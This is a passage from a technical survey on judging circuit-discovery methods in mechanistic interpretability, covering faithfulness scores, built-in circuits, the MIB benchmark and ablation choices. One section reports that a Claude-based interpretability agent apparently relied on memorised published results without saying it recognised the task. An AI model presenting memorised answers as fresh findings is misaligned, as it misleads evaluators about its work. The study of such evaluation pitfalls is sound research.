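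In the toy network, the cancelling nodes contribute nothing to the task, while in the two-path example, one real mechanism cancels another. Each pair has a full-model effect of zero, so this measure can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Researchers can ablate the paths separately or look for prompts on which only one is active. Separate ablation can fail if backup components compensate for the loss, as they did for the Name Movers.

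Effects can also cancel across prompts. If the effect on the right answer is +2.0 on half of the prompts and −2.0 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though every individual effect is large. The spread of effects across prompts reveals this cancellation.

### What to report

Readers can spot most of these problems if a paper gives the raw scores of the empty model, the intact model and the circuit in the metric's units, an interval for the full-model effect, and the share of prompts it excluded, with the reason. For the circuit with a score of 0.8, the paper might report raw scores of 1.0 for the empty model, 3.0 for the intact model and 2.6 for the circuit. The full-model effect would then be 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 2.1 over 400 prompts, and the circuit would recover 1.6 of it, or 80%. The paper would also report that the researchers excluded 100 of the original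 500 prompts, or 20%, because the model did not prefer the right answer, and that over all 500 the effect was 1.6 and the circuit recovered 1.2 of it, or 75%.

A study that uses SAEs should also give the score with the unedited reconstruction in place. If the interval for the full-model effect includes zero or comes close to it, a study can still report the raw amounts but should leave out the ratio.

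## Where can a known right answer come from?

Researchers can compute a score correctly and still have the wrong circuit. The smaller of the two IOI circuits had the better faithfulness score even though it lacked known parts. To learn how often a method makes such mistakes, researchers need cases where they know the mechanism without relying on that method. They can build the mechanism into a network, search a very small network exhaustively, reuse a circuit already worked out by hand, or write a causal model that predicts the result of each intervention. These sources differ greatly in what they guarantee.

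### Building the circuit in

The strongest guarantee comes from writing the weights instead of training them. Lindner and colleagues (2023) did this with *Tracr*, which compiles short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. Suppose a program should compute, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "a x b x", the value at the last position is 2/4. Tracr implements the marking step in an MLP and the averaging step in a later attention head that attends equally to every position so far. Each intermediate value gets its own part of the residual stream. The researcher therefore knows which components perform each step and what each of them passes on.

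However, a compiled transformer looks little like a trained one. Its weights are sparse and its variables never overlap, whereas trained networks often seem to store several features in overlapping directions. A method that succeeds on compiled models may depend on sparse weights and separate variables.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known circuit but lets training find the weights. The procedure, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), works as follows:

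1. The researchers write a causal model of the task, such as a Tracr program or a simplified IOI algorithm, and assign each of its variables to particular components of an untrained transformer.
2. They draw two inputs, a base and a source, and choose a variable. They run the causal model on the base input with that variable set to its value on the source input, and record the output.
3. They run the transformer on the base input, but copy in the activations that the variable's components have on the source input. One loss penalises any difference from the output of the causal model.
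4. They also copy source activations into components outside the circuit. Another loss penalises the transformer if this changes its answer to the base input.
5. A last loss trains the transformer to give the right answer when nobody intervenes.

Without step 4, the network could compute the answer a second time in components that have no assigned role, so researchers could not say that a component outside the circuit does not matter.

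Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind for MIB. It has six layers of four heads each and a residual stream of only 64 numbers, and it performs IOI with a simplified version of the published circuit. Training took 70 hours on one H100 GPU. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can score a method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. Unlike plain faithfulness, this measure also penalises a method for missing parts of the circuit.

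SIIT guarantees less than Tracr because training only approximates the causal model. Low losses show that the swaps had the intended effects on inputs like those used in training, but not how a component encodes its variable or what happens when an intervention produces activations unlike any seen in training. Researchers can also plant a hidden pathway to test whether a method wrongly identifies it as the mechanism.

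### Overlap with published circuits

Nobody knows the circuit of an ordinary language model in advance, so researchers have often judged a new method by how much its circuits overlap with those that people found by hand. They may report recall (the share of the hand-found circuit that the method found), precision (the share of the method's circuit that is also in the hand-found one), or the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

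Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested whether high overlap means that a circuit works. They studied edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast substitute for patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections in turn. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP estimates the effect of patching as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The estimate goes wrong when the loss is flat at the clean input but changes on the way to the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. They found five points sufficient.

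Edge attribution patching (EAP) was known to recover hand-found circuits well, but the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the published indirect object identification (IOI) circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 51% on a task where the model completes a year so that a war ends after it began.

Suppose information flows from A to B to C. A circuit that contains all three nodes but lacks the connection from A to B has perfect node overlap and does nothing. Something similar happened when GPT-2 small had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. At around 250 connections, the EAP circuit overlapped more with a circuit built from exact patching scores than the EAP-IG circuit did. Yet the EAP circuit's faithfulness was poor, while the EAP-IG circuit's was good. Hanna and colleagues think EAP had missed the connection from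 the input to the first MLP, which overlap counts the same as any other connection even though much of the later computation depends on it.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks share a mechanism. Across pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated at 0.86 with the faithfulness of one task's circuit on the other task, but at moderate overlap, faithfulness could be high or low. For example, the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" followed by "gems") and the circuit for naming a country's capital had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetric overlap score cannot capture this difference. Recall can, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

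Faithfulness still does not replace ground truth, because a faithful circuit can omit components that work against the behaviour. Overlap with a complete reference circuit would reveal the omission, but published circuits are seldom good enough for this purpose. The IOI circuit failed the hardest version of its own completeness test. It also lists no MLPs, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task without them, so Hanna and colleagues had to leave MLPs out of their overlap scores. A method that finds a real component the original researchers missed gets a lower precision score.

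### Scoring automated researchers

Researchers also use published circuits to grade AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses, including IOI in two models. The agent received the list of components and had to explain what each one does. It could patch activations, inspect attention patterns, and use the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into next-token predictions. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

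The agent came reasonably close to the human analyses, but a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass, did about as well. The matching may also have been too lenient, since GPT-5 had to pick one of the published descriptions. The year-completion circuit has only two descriptions, so even a vague explanation has a good chance of being matched to the right one.

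Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust these scores, one being that some of the published descriptions are doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of the small open model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could score lower because its answer differed from the published description.

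The score also doesn't reflect how an agent reached its answer. The agent wrote new prompts to test its hypotheses, such as sentences with companies in place of people. The one-pass system could not do this, but it gets the same score as the agent if both arrive at the published description.

The most serious problem is that the answers may be in the training data. Claude listed the heads in the IOI circuit by number and described their functions when asked about the circuit without any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised it. Memorisation was easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis and mostly avoided the paper's terminology. For a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

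Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on evidence by mixing the experimental results with shuffled copies. Accuracy on IOI dropped sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone cannot explain the scores. Accuracy declined little below that level, which could mean that Claude still found the signal in the noise or that it fell back on memory.

Their alternative requires no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair, they exchange the weights that determine where the heads look (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what the heads write (OV). The distance between the heads is

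$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities move. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the human groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the best runs of both automated systems scored 0.30, above the human groups' 0.16. The rank correlation between the score and agreement with the human groups was 0.74 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 0.03 on IOI in Pythia-160M.

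Haklay and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it has limits. It checks only how an agent groups heads, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Two heads that hardly affect the output on the test prompts would also look interchangeable, even if they behave differently on other prompts. Heads in different layers may do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and swapping their weights would then break both.

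### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB tries to avoid depending on human descriptions by testing what happens under intervention. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding named variables inside activations. Both use IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which come in an easy and a challenge set. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. MIB includes four ordinary language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B) and the small model with the built-in IOI circuit. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit them for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

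The benchmark does not test every model on every task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, describes a rule that a model must reach 75% accuracy on a task to be tested on it. The published results do not follow this rule strictly, since they include Llama on IOI, where its accuracy is 71%, and Gemma on addition, where it is 65%.

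The circuit-finding track uses the two summary scores described earlier. Mueller and colleagues call the area under the faithfulness curve the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the area between the curve and 1 the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. To compare circuits made of different units, they count a component as all of its outgoing connections, and part of its output as the matching fraction of those connections.

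EAP-IG did best on average. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. Circuits made of whole nodes did worse than those made of connections, probably because including a node also includes many of its connections.

Exact patching sometimes did worse than EAP-IG, which approximates it. On IOI with Qwen, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also measures the effect of each connection separately, and these effects may not predict the effect of removing thousands of connections together.

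In this track, only the small model with the built-in circuit has a known right answer, and the methods rank differently on it than on the other eleven combinations. Those eleven measure faithfulness, which shows which methods find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, but not whether those circuits are complete.

**Finding variables.** In this track, the right answer comes from a causal model of the task, which predicts a specific output for every intervention. One hypothesis is that language models add numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If someone sets the carry in the first sum to its value in the second, the causal model gives 32. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If it now also answers 32, the intervention counts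 as a success. The share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a contrasting input $c$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model with variable $X$ taken from $c$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the language model with the features $\Pi$ taken from $c$. For IOI, the score is instead the squared error, because its causal model predicts a logit difference.

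The benchmark compares several ways of choosing $\Pi$. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation vector. Masking learns which dimensions to copy, which can be the activation's ordinary dimensions, its principal components, or SAE features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains new directions in the activation so that copying them produces the output the causal model predicts. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over layers.

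| What to copy | Answer position, easy ARC, Gemma | Answer position, colour questions, Llama | Country of a city, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 | 77 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 63 | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 58 | 49 | 38 |
| Entire activation | 43 | 46 | 49 | 35 |

DAS usually scored highest, which is unsurprising because it is trained on the objective that the test measures. The SAE result attracted more attention. SAEs are supposed to split activations into more meaningful units, but SAE features scored lower on average than ordinary dimensions in all 16 combinations of model and variable. The gap was one to four points on the questions about cities and larger on most of the others.

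This is evidence against using the public SAEs that Mueller and colleagues tested to isolate these variables, but it doesn't show that the SAEs' features are meaningless. The interventions kept the reconstruction error from the base input, so any part of a variable that the SAE failed to capture kept its old value. Masking the ordinary dimensions avoids this problem because there is no reconstruction error. A fairer test of the features would also report how much of the variable is in the error.

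The test's validity can depend on the choice of contrasting inputs. When the contrasting sums differed from the originals only in whether they produced a carry, patching Llama's middle layers appeared to move the carry. But in those sums, changing the carry always also changes the tens digit of the answer. When the contrasting sums were chosen at random, the effect disappeared. Mueller and colleagues conclude that they had probably found the tens digit rather than the carry.

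An intervention can also succeed trivially at the end of the network. The next token depends only on the last-layer activation at the final position, so copying that entire activation always transfers the answer. An accuracy of 100% there is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The causal model is a hypothesis, so the scores need more careful interpretation than those from a built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that the low carry scores could mean either that the methods missed the carry variable or that Llama and Gemma do not carry the one. A high score is evidence that the language model uses the tested variable, but not that it follows every other step of the causal model, and a different causal model may predict the same outputs.

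### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The 2025 competition produced new entries for both tracks, including eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled training data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. It then chose a mix of helpful and high-impact connections. The third team scored entire paths from input to output.

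On IOI with Qwen, the path-scoring method had a CMD of 0.57, closer to the 0.72 of random circuits than to the 0.02 of EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines.

Some of the smaller gains are uncertain for another reason. The results tables are labelled "private test set", but their baseline scores are identical to those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public set. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the resampling method has a CPR of 1.89. EAP-IG scored 1.85 on the public set and 1.89 on the private set, so the resampling method's gain disappears if the private set is the right comparison. The averaging method's 2.43 is clearly higher than EAP-IG's score on either set, but its lead over exact patching shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 when the private-set baseline is used. Scores this far above 1 also reflect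 overshoot rather than a closer match to the model.

In the variable track, one team submitted two methods that used low-dimensional and non-linear transformations of the activations and improved substantially on the baselines. More flexible transformations can capture variables that linear directions miss, but they also make it easier to fit the predicted outputs without finding anything the model uses.

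### When several answers are right

All of these tests become harder to interpret if a network has more than one valid explanation. Researchers can check this directly in very small networks by testing every possible subcircuit. Ten components have only 1,024 subsets, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have more than $10^{43}$, which is too many to test.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated the explanations of small MLPs trained on logical functions. They tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), neither approach led to a unique answer. Several circuits made no errors, each circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under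 intervention. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

A toy network shows how two interpretations can both pass every test. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. One hidden unit computes $h_1 = a + b$. The other, $h_2$, is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above 0.

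One description of the network, in terms of logic, is that $h_1$ checks whether at least one input is 1, $h_2$ checks whether both are, and the answer is yes if the first holds without the second. Another, in terms of arithmetic, is that $h_1$ is the sum, $h_2$ is the carry, and the network subtracts twice the carry from the sum and checks whether anything is left. Both descriptions predict the right answer for all four inputs. They also agree on the result of every possible swap. For example, copying $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives $2 - 0 = 2$, so the answer is yes, as both descriptions predict.

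A researcher can tell the two descriptions apart by reading the number before the final cut-off. The arithmetic description predicts the 2, while the logical one gives no reason for the number to differ from the usual 1. So the evidence sometimes fails to identify an explanation only because the researcher looks at a coarse output. In other cases, such as two identical parallel subcircuits, a finer output would not help, and the correct description has to include both subcircuits.

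Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for non-uniqueness in ordinary language models, using Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence of five tokens reappeared in a text, the models had to copy the token that had followed it earlier. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. For each condition, they extracted a circuit three times with ACDC, a method that removes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes, which gave 75 circuits across the models.

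The circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. These differences are weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were interchangeable between bands, and repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits.

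A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the main study's analysis then detected the difference. The main study could still have missed very small effects, and specialisation at particular token positions or within components.

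Many studies run a circuit with every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the method rejected. This can hide the problem, because different circuits perform alike when they include so many extra connections. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe ACDC as drawing from a set of equally valid circuits. This is true if "valid" means sufficient for the task. If the aim is to describe what the model ordinarily does, each extracted circuit may be incomplete, because several redundant routes can be active at once and ACDC has to drop some of them to find a small circuit.

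Overlap with a single reference circuit is hard to interpret. If two runs of the same method share only 60% of their connections, a 60% overlap with the reference may be the best that method can do. Researchers should report the overlap between repeated runs alongside the overlap with the reference, and test each circuit on the other's inputs.

### Are built-in circuits too artificial?

The main objection to compiled and specially trained models is that a method could recover every circuit planted in them and still fail on a model trained in the ordinary way. Designers of these test models choose a clean algorithm and give each variable its own components. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has backup heads, heads that make the right answer less likely, and heads that serve several tasks.

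This is a good reason not to trust a method on ordinary models just because it scores well here. But if a method cannot find a simple circuit that somebody put there, its discoveries in a larger model deserve less trust. Built-in circuits also let researchers count false discoveries and missing parts, which they cannot do reliably on ordinary models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the small transformers with two rules for a similar purpose. Without them, they could not have ruled out a fault in the method when it failed to find specialised circuits in Pythia.

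Using ordinary models doesn't ensure that results carry over either. EAP-IG had the best average in MIB, but on the copying task it recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the Pythia models above 160 million parameters. ACDC recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that choosing the highest-scoring connections can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces.

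Designers also choose some of the artificiality. The designer of an SIIT model writes the causal model, and could include a backup route that takes over when the main one fails, or a component that lowers the right answer's score. The IOI model in MIB uses a simplified circuit, so a method's score there gives little evidence about whether it can handle the features that made the original circuit so difficult to analyse.

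## Why do different interventions give different verdicts on the same circuit?

Even when researchers know every weight in a network, the correct circuit can depend on how they remove the rest of the network. In the compiled Tracr transformer that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the attention head that does the averaging uses a direct connection from the input only to get each token's position. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt of the same length leaves the positions and the output unchanged, so by this test the connection does not belong in the circuit. Setting the value to zero instead removes the positions the head needs, so by this second test the connection does belong.

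Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, used this example to explain why three automatic circuit-finding methods had failed to fully recover the reference circuits of two compiled models in earlier work. The methods used resampling, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, but the reference circuits listed the connections that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to score individual connections and compared the results with the connections that resampling requires, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

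### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

- the units of the circuit, such as layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components (nodes), single connections (edges) or entire paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean activations in a corrupted one
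- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Zhang and Nanda had already compared some of these options for activation patching. Miller and colleagues covered more options and applied them to three published circuits.

The replacement value determines what information the component loses.

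| Replacement | What the component loses | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | Does the behaviour need this component's output at all? |
| Average over a set of prompts | What varies between those prompts | Does the behaviour need information that distinguishes these prompts? |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | This prompt's information, with the other prompt's in its place | Does the behaviour need this prompt's value rather than the other's? |

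On IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at the end of the sentence. Mean ablation replaces activations outside the circuit with their average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

The difference between mean ablation and resampling is easiest to see when researchers ablate an entire model. One of the three circuits comes from Pythia 2.8B, which has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If researchers mean-ablate every component, the model gets about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. If they instead resample every component from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because the activations now favour that athlete's sport. A circuit can therefore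 score badly under resampling either because it lacks information or because wrong information from the resampled components outside it outweighs the correct information it has.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can both put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Mean ablation can do this because the average of many activations may not resemble any of them. Resampling uses activations from real prompts, but it combines activations from different prompts in one run, and that combination may never occur naturally either.

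Ablating nodes and ablating edges can give different verdicts when a circuit specifies its connections. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C and the connection from A to B, but not the one from A to C. If the researcher ablates only the heads outside the circuit, A can still send information to C, so the circuit's score includes the effect of a connection it does not contain. Ablating the edges outside the circuit blocks that connection.

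Restoring and corrupting can also give different verdicts on the same circuit. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher can corrupt all the connections outside it in a clean run, or restore its components in a corrupted run. In the first test, clean information can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, the restored components send clean information to every later component, including those outside the circuit, so a circuit can score well even if it relies on those outside components.

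### Rescoring the IOI and Docstring circuits

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads at the token positions their circuit specifies, and the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher, with a median well above 100% at the specified positions. They find this concerning because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and positions, so ablating edges at the specified positions is the closest test of the original claim.

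Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring the specified positions also lowered the scores. Choices that researchers might not report mattered too. The circuit's score was higher when the sentence mentioned the two names in one order than in the other, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average. It was also higher when the percentages were averaged over prompts than when one average was divided by another.

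The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points across prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

The Docstring circuit comes from a four-layer transformer without MLPs that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. The original researchers tested it by resampling whole nodes at every token position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. They suggest that the original researchers would have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled edges, and perhaps more if they had mean-ablated them. Scores were low when the test restricted the circuit to its specified token positions, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves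 out.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a task cannot be separated from the ablation that tests it. This is convincing for the replacement value, since zero and mean ablation require a circuit to do different things. But for some of their six choices, one option is better than another. For example, they note that researchers who describe a circuit by its connections should ablate connections. They also suggest that another ablation might have led the original researchers to a different algorithm. This is plausible but untested for IOI and Docstring, because Miller and colleagues rescored the finished circuits and did not repeat the search by hand.

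### Redundancy and self-repair

Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even when both experiments are sound. If two components carry the same information and either is sufficient to produce the answer, patching in one can produce the behaviour, but ablating one leaves the behaviour intact because neither is necessary.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out the disagreement exactly for an idealised network. The network adds up the contributions of its components, and the sign of the total determines its decision. Let $c_i(x)$ be the contribution of component $i$ on input $x$. Copying the component from a run on input $A$ into a run on input $B$ changes the total by

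$$c_i(A) - c_i(B),$$

whereas deleting it from the run on $B$ changes the total by

$$-c_i(B).$$

Patching measures how much the contribution differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how large it is on one of them. Either effect can be larger than the other.

For example, suppose a network's decision depends on the sign of a sum of two components, each contributing 3 on input $A$ and −1 on input $B$. The totals are 6 and −2, so the network decides differently on the two inputs. Patching either component from $A$ into $B$ gives 3 − 1 = 2, which flips the decision on $B$. Ablating either component leaves 3 on $A$ and −1 on $B$, so neither decision changes. A researcher who only patches would conclude that each component controls the decision, while one who only ablates would conclude that neither matters.

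Deleting a component can also have an effect when patching it has none. If a component contributes 5 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but deleting it shifts the total by 5. The connection that carries token positions in the compiled model is an example.

In Khemais's theorem, ablation means editing the weights so that the contribution disappears from every run. On any single run of the idealised network, this is the same as setting the contribution to zero. The theorem therefore compares zero ablation with resampling as much as it compares editing weights with editing activations.

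Nothing in this network reacts to an ablation, so the two methods can disagree even without self-repair. In real networks, later components also react. Khemais cites earlier work on the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model change their behaviour and partly compensate when an attention layer is ablated. An ablation score then measures only the damage that remains after this partial repair, as when the IOI circuit lost its three Name Movers.

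Researchers can tell redundancy from self-repair by checking whether the other components' outputs change after the ablation. With redundancy, the remaining component was already active and can keep producing the same output, while in self-repair a later component's output has to change to compensate. Holding the later components at their original values prevents the repair and reveals the ablated component's direct contribution.

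Khemais uses small transformers trained on synthetic tasks and leaves the test on a real pretrained model to a companion analysis. The formulas are exact for an additive network and become less reliable where components interact. Across 39 ablations, the additive model tended to predict the edited network worse the more the ablated components interacted (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 ablations suggested a clear threshold for when the model works, but the other 25 did not confirm it.

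### Interactions between components

Suppose the output depends on a component's activation $m$ and on $b$, the information that bypasses the component. A transformer always has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past every head and MLP. Now let the output contain a product of the two:

$$Y = \alpha m + \beta b + \gamma m b$$

On the clean prompt the values are $m$ and $b$, and on the corrupted prompt they are $m'$ and $b'$. Corrupting the component in the clean run lowers the output by

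$$Y(m,b) - Y(m',b) = (m-m')(\alpha + \gamma b).$$

Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the output by

$$Y(m,b') - Y(m',b') = (m-m')(\alpha + \gamma b').$$

The two effects differ by

$$\gamma\,(m-m')(b-b'),$$

which is the interaction. It is zero if the output has no product term, or if either $m$ or $b$ has the same value on both prompts. With clean values of 1 and corrupted values of 0, three simple outputs give very different results.

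| Output | Effect of restoring the component | Effect of corrupting it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m + b$ (independent) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $m + b - mb$ (either is enough) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $mb$ (both are needed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row again shows redundancy. A researcher who only corrupts components would score both redundant parts as zero, and one who only restores components would do the same to both parts of a mechanism that needs the two together.

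Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same decomposition holds for any component of a transformer. They call the effect of corrupting a component the natural indirect effect and the effect of restoring it the pure indirect effect. The natural effect is the pure effect plus the interaction. (Pearl's original definition of the natural effect instead corresponds to restoring.) The interaction grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations and with the curvature of the function that the later layers compute. In the example above, that curvature is $\gamma$.

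Researchers often use corruption to rank components by importance, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether restoration would produce the same ranking. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the corrupted sentence differs by one word. The correlation was 0.509 on IOI with three new names in the corrupted sentence, and 0.513 on Greater-Than, the task of completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. It was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

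Tests on compiled models are unlikely to reveal this problem. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, because Tracr stores each variable separately and most operations add their effects.

The IOI heads show how large the interactions can be. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, in units of the logit difference.

| Head | Role | Restoring | Interaction | Corrupting |
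|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads when researchers restore it and twelfth when they corrupt it. Head 9.6, a Name Mover, ranks second when restored but 142nd when corrupted, so a researcher who only corrupted heads might think it pushes the model away from the right answer. Induction Head 5.5 has almost no effect when restored alone, because its information about the repeated name is useful only when other heads are processing the same sentence.

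### Remedies that do not work

Ranking heads by restoration removes the interaction, but it misses parts of the circuit that corruption finds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the four Backup Name Movers that behave most like the regular ones rank between 4th and 12th when restored, compared with between 15th and 128th when corrupted. However, corruption places all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads in the top 26, while restoration places only one of them there.

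Another option is to make the clean and corrupted prompts more similar. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, the rankings correlate at 0.919. However, all four Induction Heads then drop out of the top 26 under corruption as well. The corrupted sentence still repeats a name, so the comparison no longer tests how the model detects repetition. The two rankings agree mainly because neither measures that part of the mechanism.

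Patching whole groups of heads captures interactions within each group but adds interactions between groups. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, and ablating them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit has already been ablated, the same heads push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. A faithfulness score measures only the effect of ablating these heads while the circuit is intact, so it cannot be used to predict what they do in a model without the circuit.

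Testing every combination of components would settle such questions, but there are far too many. Testing even two MLPs one at a time can understate their combined effect. On the Greater-Than task, ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because each partly compensates for the other.

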